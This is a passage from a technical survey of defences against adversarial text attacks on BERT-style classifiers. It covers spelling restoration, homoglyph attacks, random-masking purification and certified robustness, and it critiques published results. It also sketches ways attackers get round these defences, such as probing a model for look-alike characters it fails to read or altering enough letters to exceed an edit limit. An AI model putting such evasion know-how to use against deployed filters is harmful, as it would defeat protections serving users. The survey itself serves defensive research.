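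The solution is to give more weight to the possibility that the writer typed the word correctly. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) assigns this a fixed probability α and divides the remaining 1 − α equally among the word's spelling variations. If α is 0.99 and "rapid" has five variations, the chance of typing "vapid" for "rapid" is 0.01 / 5 = 0.002. "Vapid" would then be replaced only if the context favoured "rapid" by more than 495 to 1. The ratio in the table is far lower, so "vapid" would be kept. But the same weighting also makes the method less likely to undo an attacker's change of "best" to "beast".

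### How BERT-Defense works

BERT-Defense has no separate step for finding suspicious words. It treats every word as possibly altered and works through five steps:

1. It splits the text at spaces and computes the edit distance from each word, or part of a word, to the pieces in BERT's vocabulary. Inserting, deleting or substituting a letter counts as one edit, and so does swapping two neighbours.
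2. It lists ways of cutting each word into pieces, since "runningin" may be one damaged word or two words run together. The cost of a cut is the sum of the smallest edit distances of its parts. One cut for each word makes a segmentation hypothesis for the whole sentence, and a softmax over the negative total costs gives each hypothesis a probability. The system keeps at most ten.
3. Within each hypothesis, it masks one position and has BERT predict the piece there. At every other position j, BERT receives an average of the candidates' embeddings, weighted by their current probabilities: Σ Pⱼ(w) e(w).
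4. It multiplies BERT's probabilities by the spelling probabilities, uses the result as the new weights at that position, and moves on to another position. A hypothesis with n pieces gets 2n of these updates.
5. It takes the most probable piece at each position, which gives one sentence per hypothesis. GPT, a language model that predicts text from left to right, scores the sentences. The system multiplies a probability based on this score by the hypothesis's probability from step 2 and outputs the best sentence.

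*Estimating Post-OCR Denoising Complexity on Numerical Texts* (2023) notes that correctors using context predict each word from earlier guesses about its neighbours, and those guesses may be wrong. The averaged embeddings deal with this problem by letting both "funny" and "funky" contribute until there is better evidence. BERT was not trained on such averages, but Keller and colleagues found that it still made sensible predictions from them.

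Repeating the updates can make the system too confident in an early mistake because it counts the same evidence twice, which the product rule doesn't account for. By the second pass, a word's spelling has already influenced the estimates of its neighbours, and these in turn help to predict the word.

A second version of BERT-Defense adjusts its edit distances to account for known attacks. Substituting a look-alike character adds less to the distance, inserting a vowel into a word with no vowels adds 0.3 instead of 1, and an anagram counts as a single edit. Both versions are slow. Restoring a sentence took 8 seconds on average, compared with 1.3 for a simple spellchecker and 0.1 for the recurrent word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues.

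### A recogniser that learns the combination

Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser also uses both letters and context, but it learns how to weigh them instead of using a formula. It is trained to recover the original words in film reviews where every word has had a letter added, dropped, swapped or replaced by one from a neighbouring key. Its output vocabulary is 10,000 words.

The defense ignores the order of a word's inner letters, so swapping two of them does not change its input. With the version that replaces unfamiliar words with "a", BERT's accuracy was 88.3% both on clean sentences and under the one-swap attack. The same attack cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 64.1%. Added letters do change the defense's input, and accuracy with the defense was 78.0% under the attack that adds them.

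How the recogniser treats unfamiliar words largely determines how much accuracy is lost on clean text. BERT's clean accuracy, 90.3% without a defence, fell by 0.5 points when the recogniser passed unfamiliar words through unchanged, by 1.0 when a broader recogniser handled them, and by 2.0 when the neutral word "a" replaced them. On 200 sentence pairs that a classifier had to label as paraphrases or not, the neutral word lowered clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% because it replaced correctly spelled names. Passing unfamiliar words through did not lower clean accuracy on these pairs, and under two letter edits it nearly matched the neutral word, with 81.5% accuracy against 82.5%.

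Pruthi and colleagues also measure each version's sensitivity, which reflects how many distinct outputs it leaves an attacker. They alter one word in every way an attack allows, run the recogniser on all the results, and divide the number of distinct inputs the classifier receives by the number of alterations. For a word-piece classifier such as BERT, the average was 30.3% with unfamiliar words passed through, 14.7% with the broader recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. The neutral word lowers sensitivity by discarding information, and it does this to clean text too.

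### Testing restoration

Keller and colleagues tested BERT-Defense on 400 sentences under 19 attack scenarios, which covered their ten kinds of letter-level attack, several strengths of phonetic respelling, and combinations of attacks. They compared it with Pyspellchecker, which ranks corrections by edit distance and word frequency, and with the recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues. They measured how closely the output matched the original sentence and did not run a classifier. Their measures included edit distance and MoverScore, which uses BERT to compare meanings and gives higher scores to closer matches.

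| Attack (MoverScore) | BERT-Defense | BERT-Defense, adjusted distances | Spellchecker | Recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Vowels dropped | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Inner letters shuffled | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| All letters shuffled | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Two random attacks | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Two random attacks, stronger | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

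The recogniser nearly matched the standard BERT-Defense when the attack shuffled only inner letters, as expected from its design, but fell far behind when the attack also moved the first and last letters. The adjusted distances helped most with the attacks they were designed for. On keyboard typos they lowered the MoverScore, although the average edit distance rose only from 2.0 to 2.4.

Under the strongest attack, the standard BERT-Defense's output was closer to the original in meaning than the spellchecker's but further from it in spelling, with an average edit distance of 22.3 against 20.5. This is because BERT-Defense favors fluent sentences. It turned a badly damaged version of a headline beginning "china gives us regulators access" into "haine gave us regulators space to turn us over". The spellchecker's output for the same headline made no sense, so a reader would at least have noticed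 the failure.

Keller and colleagues also paid 27 crowd-workers to restore sentences after showing each worker three examples. On 40 sentences from each of nine attack scenarios, the standard BERT-Defense did slightly worse than the workers, and the version with adjusted distances did as well as they did. People were better with phonetic respellings and struggled when all the letters were shuffled.

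Ablation experiments support using spelling evidence. Under two random attacks, removing the edit distances worsened the results most, because BERT often had too little intact context to predict from. Removing BERT also made the results considerably worse. Removing GPT made no clear difference, so most users could skip step 5.

On unattacked sentences, BERT-Defense introduced a few more errors than the spellchecker and fewer than the recogniser. The crowd-workers made slightly more mistakes than BERT-Defense, because people make errors when they copy text. These results don't show how many points of accuracy a classifier would lose on such sentences, because it can ignore a changed "the" but fail because of one changed adjective.

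### UMPS and the effect on classification

Ge, Hu and Zhao (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy NLP*, measured that effect when they compared their defence, UMPS, with BERT-Defense and the recogniser. UMPS has two stages, the first of which deals with misspellings. It masks each word missing from a fixed vocabulary, has RoBERTa suggest eight replacements, and picks the one spelled most like the masked word.

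It measures similarity with the Jaro-Winkler score, which runs from 0 to 1. If two words of lengths a and b share m letters in nearby positions, and t is half the number of those letters that are out of order, the Jaro score is

J = ⅓ × (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m)

Winkler's addition raises the score for words that begin with the same letters. In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, the suggestions for the misspelling "flim" include "video", "film" and "movie". "Film" scores about 0.93 and the other two about 0.48.

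The first stage uses context only to shortlist candidates, then chooses among them by spelling. It therefore can't change "vapid" to "rapid" as long as "vapid" is in the vocabulary. Unlike the product rule, it also has a cutoff, so it can't recover a word ranked below eighth by context, however clear the letters are. It would probably fail on "disapponitment", as DISP did.

The second stage deals with synonym attacks. It selects the 10% of words that most influence the classifier, looks up their synonyms in WordNet, and chooses those that are most predictable in the sentence according to GPT-2. It can also change clean text, for example by replacing "creative" with "innovative".

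Ge and colleagues tested the defences on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. TextBugger, one of their attacks, mixes letter edits with word replacements. These are the results for a BERT classifier:

| | SST-2: clean | SST-2: TextBugger | SST-2: PWWS | IMDB: clean | IMDB: TextBugger | IMDB: PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.1% | 28.1% | 33.5% | 93.6% | 14.8% | 54.3% |
| Recogniser | 88.4% | 76.8% | 47.6% | 93.2% | 86.9% | 74.3% |
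| BERT-Defense | 87.3% | 81.8% | 57.5% | 91.1% | 87.3% | 76.0% |
| UMPS | 89.6% | 83.1% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 88.3% | 79.6% |

All three defences do well against TextBugger, with only small differences between them. UMPS's large lead against PWWS on SST-2 comes mainly from its synonym stage. Since the attacks appear to have targeted the undefended classifiers, all the figures are probably higher than a dynamic test would give.

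On clean text, BERT-Defense introduced fewer errors than the recogniser in Keller and colleagues' sentence comparisons, but Ge and colleagues found that it lowered classifier accuracy more. With one classifier, accuracy on SST-2 fell by 2.8 points with BERT-Defense and 1.7 with the recogniser, and on IMDB by 2.5 and 0.4 points. The two other classifiers they tested also lost more accuracy with BERT-Defense on both datasets. This may be because BERT-Defense makes fluent errors. A well-formed wrong word can lead a classifier to the wrong label, whereas a garbled word gives it little information. Ge and colleagues describe UMPS as preserving the original accuracy, but it lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.3 points across the three classifiers and two datasets.

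### Look-alike letters

Some attackers replace letters with identical or nearly identical characters, such as a Cyrillic "о" for a Latin "o". In *BitAbuse*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected real examples from emails that people reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud. They argue that standard BERT is poorly suited to restoring such text because attackers often alter most of the words, leaving little intact context. They instead trained a version of BERT that reads and predicts single characters.

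On the real attacks, this model restored 99.8% of words correctly, compared with 89.1% for a spellchecker and 71.7% for GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. GPT-4o mini's score understates its ability because the test counted words in the wrong position as errors, and the model sometimes refused to process the threatening emails. On artificial attacks, which used a wider range of characters, the character model's accuracy was 95.3%, but it fell to 53.2% when the researchers trained it on only 1% of the data. Its errors include "rktcoin" for "bitcoin", which a dictionary would have ruled out. Every sentence in the collection contains altered characters, so the scores don't measure the damage to clean sentences.

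Larger language models can undo many look-alike characters without special training. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes how an attacker can get around this by asking the model about each character and using the ones it fails to recognise. Most popular models failed on one variant of the digit 7 that people read easily.

Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov (2026), in *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*, did count the damage their corrector caused in correct text. They worked with documents that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters, where scanning errors produce the same confusions as attacks. Their corrector reads text as bytes, so look-alike letters are different inputs. They trained it on artificial errors with the same mix of types as in real scans. If its output differs from a line by more than three edits, the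 system keeps the original line.

| | Look-alike errors repaired | Correct characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 7.2% | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model | 52.4% | 1,132 |
| Byte model, not adapted to the documents | 69.8% | 286 |
| Byte model, adapted, with the edit limit | 91.3% | 84 |

The general model did much of its damage by rewriting reference codes such as "KMK 2.01.03-19" as if they were misspelled words. Ochilov and colleagues changed the training data and added the edit limit at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. If the limit were used as a defence, an attacker could prevent any repair by changing four letters in a line.

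## Masking words at random, refilling them and voting

DISP, Mask-Defense and LMAg all test which words look suspicious or influential, so changes that pass the test get past the defence. Purification masks words at random, without trying to find the altered ones. A masked language model refills the masked words, and the process repeats several times so that no single choice of masks decides the outcome.

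The idea comes from image classification, where a defender adds random noise to a picture and uses a generative model to remove it, so that the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so in text the masks serve as the noise. For each incoming text, the defence takes five steps:

1. It makes several copies of the text.
2. In each copy, it replaces a random share of the words with masks. This share is the masking rate.
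3. A masked language model refills the masks.
4. The classifier labels every refilled copy.
5. The defence combines the results, either by averaging the class probabilities or by counting votes.

Since every input gets the same treatment, there are no false flags, but clean texts lose words too.

### How often random masks hide an attacker's changes

Suppose a text has h words, the attacker has altered d of them, and each copy masks m words. The chance that a copy hides every altered word is

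m(m − 1)…(m − d + 1) / h(h − 1)…(h − d + 1)

For a 40-word text with a masking rate of 30%, m is 12:

| Altered words | Chance that a copy hides all of them | Chance that it hides at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.67 |

With three altered words and 11 copies, most texts won't have a single copy free of the attacker's words. Purification at this rate must therefore work mainly by removing part of the attack, which can be enough when the attack has barely succeeded.

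An altered word that flips the label by itself is a harder case. It stays visible in 70% of copies, so the chance that it is masked in most of 11 copies is about 8%.

### Text Adversarial Purification

*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) uses ten copies and averages the class probabilities. It masks existing words and also inserts masks between words, so BERT adds new words as well as refilling the masked ones.

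Their classifier and filler are the same BERT model with two output layers. If X is a training text, y its label and X′ a randomly masked version, the training loss is the sum of three parts:

- the error in predicting y from X
- the error in predicting y from X′
- the error in recovering X from X′

The classifier thus learns to cope with missing words, and the filler learns the language of the dataset.

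Li, Song and Qiu also add a form of adversarial training that needs no attacked texts. It shifts the embeddings of the masked text by a small amount δ in the direction that most increases the loss. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, each step is

δ ← Π(δ + α g / ‖g‖)

Here α is the step size, and Π shortens δ if it exceeds a fixed limit. The model then learns to recover the original text from the shifted embeddings. The defender doesn't have to guess which synonyms an attacker will use, although a shift in the embeddings only roughly approximates a real substitution.

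Li, Song and Qiu tested the system on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets, with attacks that queried the defended system. They varied the number of candidate replacements that the attacker could try for each word. These are the results for BERT:

| | IMDb: undefended | IMDb: purified | AG's News: undefended | AG's News: purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.1% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 90.6% |
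| TextFooler, 12 candidates | 20.4% | 81.5% | 32.8% | 61.5% |
| BERT-Attack, 12 candidates | 18.5% | 76.7% | 34.3% | 49.7% |
| TextFooler, 50 candidates | 2.8% | 51.0% | 19.4% | 34.9% |
| BERT-Attack, 48 candidates | 3.2% | 44.5% | 14.1% | 22.5% |

The method lowers BERT's accuracy on clean text by 1.1 points on IMDb and 1.4 on AG's News, and RoBERTa's by 1.2 points on IMDb. The drop for RoBERTa on AG's News can't be calculated because the paper's five undefended results for that case are identical to those for IMDb, apparently by mistake.

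Accuracy on IMDb under TextFooler falls from 81.5% to 51.0% when the attacker can choose from 50 candidates instead of 12. Li, Song and Qiu argue that such long candidate lists damage the quality of the text, so some of these attacks may have changed what the review means. But 50 candidates is TextFooler's standard setting, so 51.0% is the fairer figure to compare with other defences.

They also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributes, using 100 IMDb reviews, so one review is worth one point:

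| | Clean: ten copies | Clean: one copy | TextFooler: ten copies | TextFooler: one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier and filler | 94% | 87% | 72% | 20% |
| Shared model | 95% | 95% | 76% | 45% |
| Shared model with adversarial training | 93% | 93% | 86% | 63% |

The undefended classifier got 94% of the reviews right on clean text and 10% under attack. With separate models for refilling and classifying, refilling a single copy lowers accuracy on clean text by 7 points, and combining ten copies recovers all of it. Training one model to do both also removes the loss, even with a single copy. Under attack, the number of copies matters most. Increasing it from one to ten adds between 23 and 52 points, but using more than ten brought no further improvement.

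One printed example shows that purification can work while restoring little of the original text. It is a positive review that begins with the writer claiming the "good common logical sense" to know that oil will run out. Against the undefended BERT, TextFooler needed only a few substitutions, such as "possess" for "have" and "spins" for "revolves", to cut the probability of the positive label from 93% to 38%. Against the purified system, it changed far more words, producing phrases such as "wonderful general sense" and "oils can not last endless", and still failed. The refilled copies kept most of those phrases and added odd ones such as "power skateboards", but the classifier gave each printed copy a 76% to 81% probability of being positive.

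### MaskPure

In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) leave the classifier, a published BERT model, unchanged and train a second BERT as the filler, to predict masked words in texts from the same dataset. MaskPure involves no adversarial training. It makes 11 copies of each text and masks 30% of the words in each copy, so classifying one text takes 11 passes through each model.

These are the results when MaskPure averages the class probabilities, again with attacks on the defended system:

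| | Clean: undefended | Clean: MaskPure | Under attack: undefended | Under attack: MaskPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, DeepWordBug | 95.9% | 96.3% | 37.1% | 68.9% |
| AG's News, TextFooler, 12 candidates | 95.9% | 95.9% | 29.5% | 63.9% |
| AG's News, TextFooler, 50 candidates | 95.9% | 95.6% | 16.5% | 53.5% |
| IMDb, DeepWordBug | 92.7% | 92.0% | 33.4% | 63.0% |
| IMDb, TextFooler, 12 candidates | 92.7% | 92.0% | 5.3% | 73.0% |

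Other ways of combining the copies gave higher accuracy under attack, up to 87.8%, partly because they give the attacker less informative scores.

On AG's News, the defence's loss of accuracy on clean text is too small to distinguish from zero. The defence's three clean results on the same 1,000 texts differ by as much as 0.7 points because the masks are random, and the undefended accuracy falls within that range.

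The IMDb results are much less precise because Gietz and Kalita tested MaskPure on only 100 reviews. The standard error of a 92% accuracy on 100 texts is about 2.7 points, so a drop of several points in clean accuracy could go unnoticed. The 92.7% accuracy without the defense must also come from a different set of reviews, since accuracy on 100 texts is always a whole percentage.

The DeepWordBug results show that purification also works against misspellings, which Li, Song and Qiu did not test. Random masking is as likely to hide a misspelled word as a substituted synonym. But the misspellings left unmasked can still cause the language model to fill the masks with the wrong words, as they can in DISP.

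Gietz and Kalita suggest that MaskPure does better than the earlier system because a shared model has to compromise between two tasks. The evidence for this is weak. When both systems average probabilities, MaskPure leads by only 2.4 points on AG's News against TextFooler with 12 candidates and trails by 8.5 on IMDb. It leads by 18.6 points on AG's News with 50 candidates, but it started from a classifier 3.9 points more accurate on clean text. In Li, Song and Qiu's own comparison, sharing the model helped, but their separate filler was ordinary BERT, which had not been trained on the dataset as MaskPure's was. Neither paper therefore isolates the effect of sharing.

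### RanMASK: masking without refilling

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, propose RanMASK, a defence that classifies the masked copies without refilling them. This is possible because BERT and RoBERTa have seen masks in pretraining, but the classifier also needs training on masked versions of the dataset, separately for each masking rate.

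RanMASK's main advantage is a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no attacker can change the output by altering up to d words. It covers misspellings as well as synonyms because it makes no assumption about what replaces a word, but it does not cover deleted words.

Let x be the original text, with h words, and let x′ be the same text with d words altered. Each copy leaves k words visible. Let p(x) be the probability that a randomly masked copy of x gets the correct label. There are two kinds of copy:

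- If the masks hide all d altered words, the masked copies of x and x′ are identical, so the classifier gives both the same label.
- If at least one altered word is visible, the copies differ. In the worst case, every such copy that was right for x is wrong for x′.

The probability that at least one altered word is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. Let β be the share of these copies that the classifier labels correctly for x. The attack can then lower the probability of a correct label by at most βΔ:

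p(x′) ≥ p(x) − βΔ

If the right-hand side is above 0.5, most copies of x′ still get the correct label, and the attack fails.

There are too many possible choices of masks to compute p(x) exactly, so Zeng and colleagues classify 5,000 randomly masked copies and use a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence. The bound is 99.9% if all 5,000 copies are classified correctly, but would be only 76% with 11 copies, even if all were classified correctly. Certifying a text therefore takes far more computation than MaskPure's normal operation.

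Gietz and Kalita point out that when the masks hide every altered word, the filler receives the same input for x and x′ and, if it is deterministic, returns the same text. MaskPure can therefore use RanMASK's certificate even though it refills the masks.

The value of β is a weaker point. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two options. Levine and Feizi, who developed the method for images, set β to 1, which is always safe. RanMASK uses β ≈ p(x), which certifies more texts. Zeng and colleagues support this approximation by showing that β and p(x) are very close when the altered words are chosen at random, but attackers choose words for their influence on the prediction.

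An invented example shows how the approximation β ≈ p(x) can wrongly certify a review. Suppose the review's sentiment depends mostly on one word, and the masking rate is 80%. The 20% of copies that show the word are all classified correctly, as are 60% of the others, so p(x) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. With β ≈ p(x), the lower limit is 0.68 − 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.544, which is above 0.5, so the method certifies the review against any one-word change. But if an attacker changes the important word so that every copy showing it is misclassified, only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of copies remain correct, and the majority vote is wrong. With β = 1, the limit is 0.68 − 0.2 = 0.48, so the method correctly does not certify the review.

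In later work, *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking to protect systems that rank texts, and *CluCERT* (2025) replaces the masked words with words of similar meaning before voting.

### The published guarantees appear to be one word too high

The term βΔ is the share of copies that have at least one altered word unmasked and are classified correctly. Subtracting it from p(x) leaves the share that have every altered word masked and are classified correctly. This share can't exceed the chance of masking every altered word, which for a single word equals the masking rate. Even a one-word guarantee therefore requires masking more than half of the text, however good the classifier is.

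Gietz and Kalita still report a one-word guarantee for MaskPure at masking rates as low as 10%. Their figures, like those of Zeng and colleagues for RanMASK, are the largest number of altered words for which the method certifies at least half of the AG's News texts. The last two columns below show the formula's results for a 40-word text with β ≈ p(x). Under that approximation, the share of correct copies has to exceed 0.5 divided by the chance of hiding all the altered words.

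| Masking rate | MaskPure: words guaranteed | RanMASK: words guaranteed | Chance of hiding that many words | Share of copies that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | – | 10% | over 500% |
| 30% | 1 | – | 30% | over 167% |
| 40% | 1 | 1 | 40% | over 125% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% | over 100% |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | 35% | over 141% |
| 70% | 2 | 2 | 48% | over 103% |
| 80% | – | 3 | 50% | over 99.6% |
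| 90% | – | 5 | 57% | over 87% |

A share above 100% is impossible, so none of MaskPure's six guarantees can hold for such a text. Reducing each guarantee by one word would make all six possible.

The likely cause is in RanMASK's published algorithm. It increases d one word at a time until the test fails, then returns the value that failed instead of the last one that passed. If the software did the same, RanMASK's guarantee on AG's News is four words, not the five given in the paper's abstract, and on SST-2 it is one word instead of two. Gietz and Kalita followed a similar procedure and may have repeated the error. If so, MaskPure would guarantee one word at masking rates of 60% and 70%, and none at the 30% it normally uses.

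Zeng and colleagues come close to noticing the problem when they point out that a two-word text with one word masked can never meet the condition. The same reasoning applies to a text of any length with half its words masked.

MaskPure can still be a good defence without a guarantee. The certificate counts only the copies that hide all the altered words, but in practice hiding some of them is often enough. With three altered words and 30% masking, 2% of copies hide all three, while 67% hide at least one.

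### What a higher masking rate costs

Masking more words hides more of an attack, but it also leaves the classifier less to read. These are the clean accuracies that the two papers report:

| Masking rate | RanMASK, AG's News | MaskPure, AG's News | RanMASK, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 96.0% | – |
| 20% | – | – | 92.4% |
| 30% | – | 96.2% | 92.4% |
| 40% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| 50% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 89.3% |
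| 60% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 84.3% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 93.1% | 83.3% |
| 80% | 92.0% | – | 81.4% |
| 90% | 91.1% | – | 49.6% |
| 95% | 85.8% | – | – |

A news item usually contains many words that point to its topic, so a few are likely to survive heavy masking. The sentiment of a one-sentence review, however, may depend on a single word. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a text whose only positive word is "love". If the masking rate is below 50%, the word remains in most copies and the vote is right, but at higher rates it is masked in most of them.

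A one-word guarantee also first becomes possible at this point, because a system can resist any change to one word only if it can label the text without that word. Such a guarantee would be undesirable when the label depends on one word, since changing "love" to "hate" ought to change the output.

On SST-2, Zeng and colleagues chose a masking rate of 30%, which did little to stop attacks. RanMASK raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 5.4% to only 8.9% when it averaged probabilities, and to 12.9% when it counted votes. Instead of masking purely at random, they then gave a higher chance of masking to words to which a BERT-based model assigned low probability, much as Mask-Defense does. This raised accuracy under attack to 23.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 90.6%.

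An independent test gives a clearer picture of the trade-off. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, whose own defence, AdvFooler, adds noise inside the classifier, trained RanMASK at two masking rates. They measured clean accuracy on the whole AG's News test set and attacked 1,000 texts. These are their results with BERT:

| | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
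|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.1% | 36.8% | 46.5% |
| RanMASK, 30% masking | 93.5% | 24.1% | 42.9% |
| RanMASK, 90% masking | 90.1% | 54.6% | 61.1% |

At 90% masking, RanMASK lowers accuracy on clean text by 5.0 points and raises it under TextFooler by 17.8, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 22% of inputs are attacks. At 30% masking, accuracy is lower than with no defence, both on clean text and under TextFooler. RoBERTa gave the same pattern, with accuracy under TextFooler of 41.0% with no defence, 35.7% at 30% masking and 54.2% at 90%.

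The 1.6-point drop on clean text at 30% masking also casts doubt on the impression from the previous table that masking 40% of a news item doesn't lower the score. Zeng and colleagues tested on random samples of 1,000 texts, and their undefended RoBERTa scored between 93.9% and 94.7% in different runs. Hoang and colleagues tested on 7,600 texts, so their result is more precise.

MaskPure did much better than RanMASK at the same 30% rate, which suggests that refilling helps. The two tests used different attack settings, though, so the comparison is loose. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, made a closer one with Alpaca, a general-purpose language model that they did not train on masked text. In their method, SelfDenoise, Alpaca refills the masks and then classifies the result:

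| | AG's News: clean | AG's News: DeepWordBug | SST-2: clean | SST-2: DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.0% | 58.5% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Masked only | 82.0% | 58.0% | 84.0% | 52.5% |
| Masked and refilled | 84.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 64.5% |

Masking alone lowered accuracy on clean text and gave almost no protection against the attack. Refilling the masked words recovered most or all of the lost clean accuracy and raised accuracy under attack by 12 points on both datasets.

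Refilling turns a text full of gaps into the kind of text the classifier was trained on. This should matter most for a classifier that wasn't trained on masks, such as Alpaca or the one in MaskPure. Refilling can't give the classifier new evidence, because the filler's only information about the hidden words comes from the visible ones.

As with LMAg, refilling too many words can change a sentence's meaning. Ji and colleagues therefore have SelfDenoise delete the masks instead of refilling them when the masking rate is above 60%, and classify the remaining words.

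A classifier can lose many words of a long text with little or no drop in accuracy. On IMDb, Hoang and colleagues found that RanMASK raised clean accuracy from 92.1% to 92.6% with BERT and from 93.2% to 94.3% with RoBERTa. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar gain and suggest that masking stops the classifier from relying on irrelevant words. However, classifying the IMDb test set took 1,752 seconds with RanMASK and 75 without it.

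Accuracy under attack also improves with text length, at least for news. At 90% masking, RanMASK's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.4% on news items of 11 to 20 words to 66.3% on those of more than 50. Accuracy on SST-2 showed no such improvement, probably because longer sentences don't contain many more sentiment words. A fixed masking rate is therefore a poor fit for a mixture of short and long texts. *AdaptDel* (2025), which deletes words instead of masking them, adapts its deletion rate to take advantage of the greater margin in longer texts.

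## Why restoration costs accuracy on clean text, and how much

On clean text, restoration turns some of the classifier's right answers into wrong ones and some of its wrong answers into right ones. The loss of accuracy is the difference:

clean cost = share turned from right to wrong − share turned from wrong to right

Published accuracies usually give only the difference between the share of predictions that restoration makes wrong and the share it corrects. On SST-2, BERT's clean accuracy was 92.3% both with and without DISP. Zhou and colleagues list 1,821 test sentences, but their clean accuracies fit a set of 872, of which BERT got 805 right each time. DISP may have changed no predictions, or it may have corrected as many as it made wrong. McDermott and colleagues measured only how often restoration makes a right prediction wrong, because they ran Mask-Defense on clean texts that the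 classifier already had right.

### Splitting the cost into its parts

In a two-class task, let A be the classifier's clean accuracy without the defence, r the chance that restoration flips a right answer, and w the chance that it flips a wrong one. Then

clean cost = A·r − (1 − A)·w

The cost is zero when w/r = A/(1 − A). For a classifier with 92% accuracy, wrong answers would have to flip at 11.5 times the rate of right ones. At 75% accuracy, three times the rate is enough. Wrong answers probably do flip more easily, since the classifier tends to be less sure of them, but an accurate classifier has few to correct. With more than two classes, a wrong label can also change to another wrong label, which doesn't improve accuracy.

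The share turned from right to wrong is itself a product:

share turned from right to wrong = share that was right and gets edited × chance that the edit makes it wrong

DISP and the spelling corrector differ both in how often they edit and in how much damage each edit does. The corrector changes about 21 correct words in an average IMDb review, so it edits nearly every review, and it lowers accuracy on clean text by 2.4 points. DISP wrongly flagged only about 0.05 words per review when an attacker had inserted a letter into a different word. If it does the same on clean reviews, it edits about one in 20, and its 0.5-point drop in accuracy means that roughly one in ten edited reviews becomes misclassified. DISP would then lose little accuracy because it rarely edits, even though each of its edits does far more damage than one of the corrector's.

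On SST-2, the corrector makes about 0.9 false flags per sentence, by the same calculation as for IMDb, and lowers accuracy on clean text by 0.6 points. That is about 0.6 points per false flag, compared with 0.1 on IMDb. A wrong edit does more harm in a 19-word sentence than in a 262-word review, but the corrector makes over 20 times as many in the review. The SST-2 figure is rough because 0.6 points is only five sentences.

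DISP made about 0.025 false flags per SST-2 sentence under the letter-insertion attack. At that rate, it would edit about 22 of the 872 clean sentences. If one in ten of those edits caused an error, two more sentences would be misclassified. DISP's unchanged accuracy on SST-2 is therefore to be expected even if its edits are as harmful there as they seem to be on IMDb.

### How an edit changes the label

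The model can fill in a word that fits the context but reverses the meaning, as when "terrible" replaces "great" in a film review. The new word then gives a sentiment classifier clear evidence for the wrong label.

Adding words can also reduce accuracy. In the 100-review test by Li, Song and Qiu, refilling a single copy with a separate model lowered clean accuracy by seven points, but by only two without the extra masks that the system inserts between words. The words that BERT added may account for five of the seven lost reviews, though the sample is too small to be sure. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* argues, relatedly, that hiding several words at once makes normal text less natural and gives the model less to rebuild it from.

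Averaging ten copies removed this loss, which suggests that most of the wrong fills varied from copy to copy. Averaging can't remove errors made by DISP or a spelling corrector, because they recur every time the system is run on the same text.

Rare words and names often cause such repeated errors. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of attacks on robots that follow written instructions, describes a spelling corrector whose vocabulary contains "pen" but not "pan". It changes "put the pan on the tray" to "put the pen on the tray", which gives the robot a valid instruction with the wrong object. A masked language model is similarly biased towards common words, even when the rare word is in its vocabulary.

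Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, tested a corrector built to avoid this problem in medical abstracts. It leaves short words and codes such as "IL-6" alone, and replaces other words only if the new word scores clearly better. In a test of 2,104 words, it made no harmful change to a correct word. On 10,000 clean abstracts, it still lowered a simple word-counting classifier's macro-F1, a score that averages performance over the classes, from 0.7732 to 0.7721. The difference is tiny and may be due to chance, but finding no harmful changes in 2,104 words does not rule them out in 10,000 abstracts.

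Restored text can also cause errors even when it has lost nothing a reader would miss. The classifier learned from text that people wrote, and restored text differs from that, with more common words and odd insertions like the "power skateboards" in Li, Song and Qiu's example. When they trained one model to both classify masked text and refill it, using a single refilled copy did not lower accuracy on the same 100 reviews.

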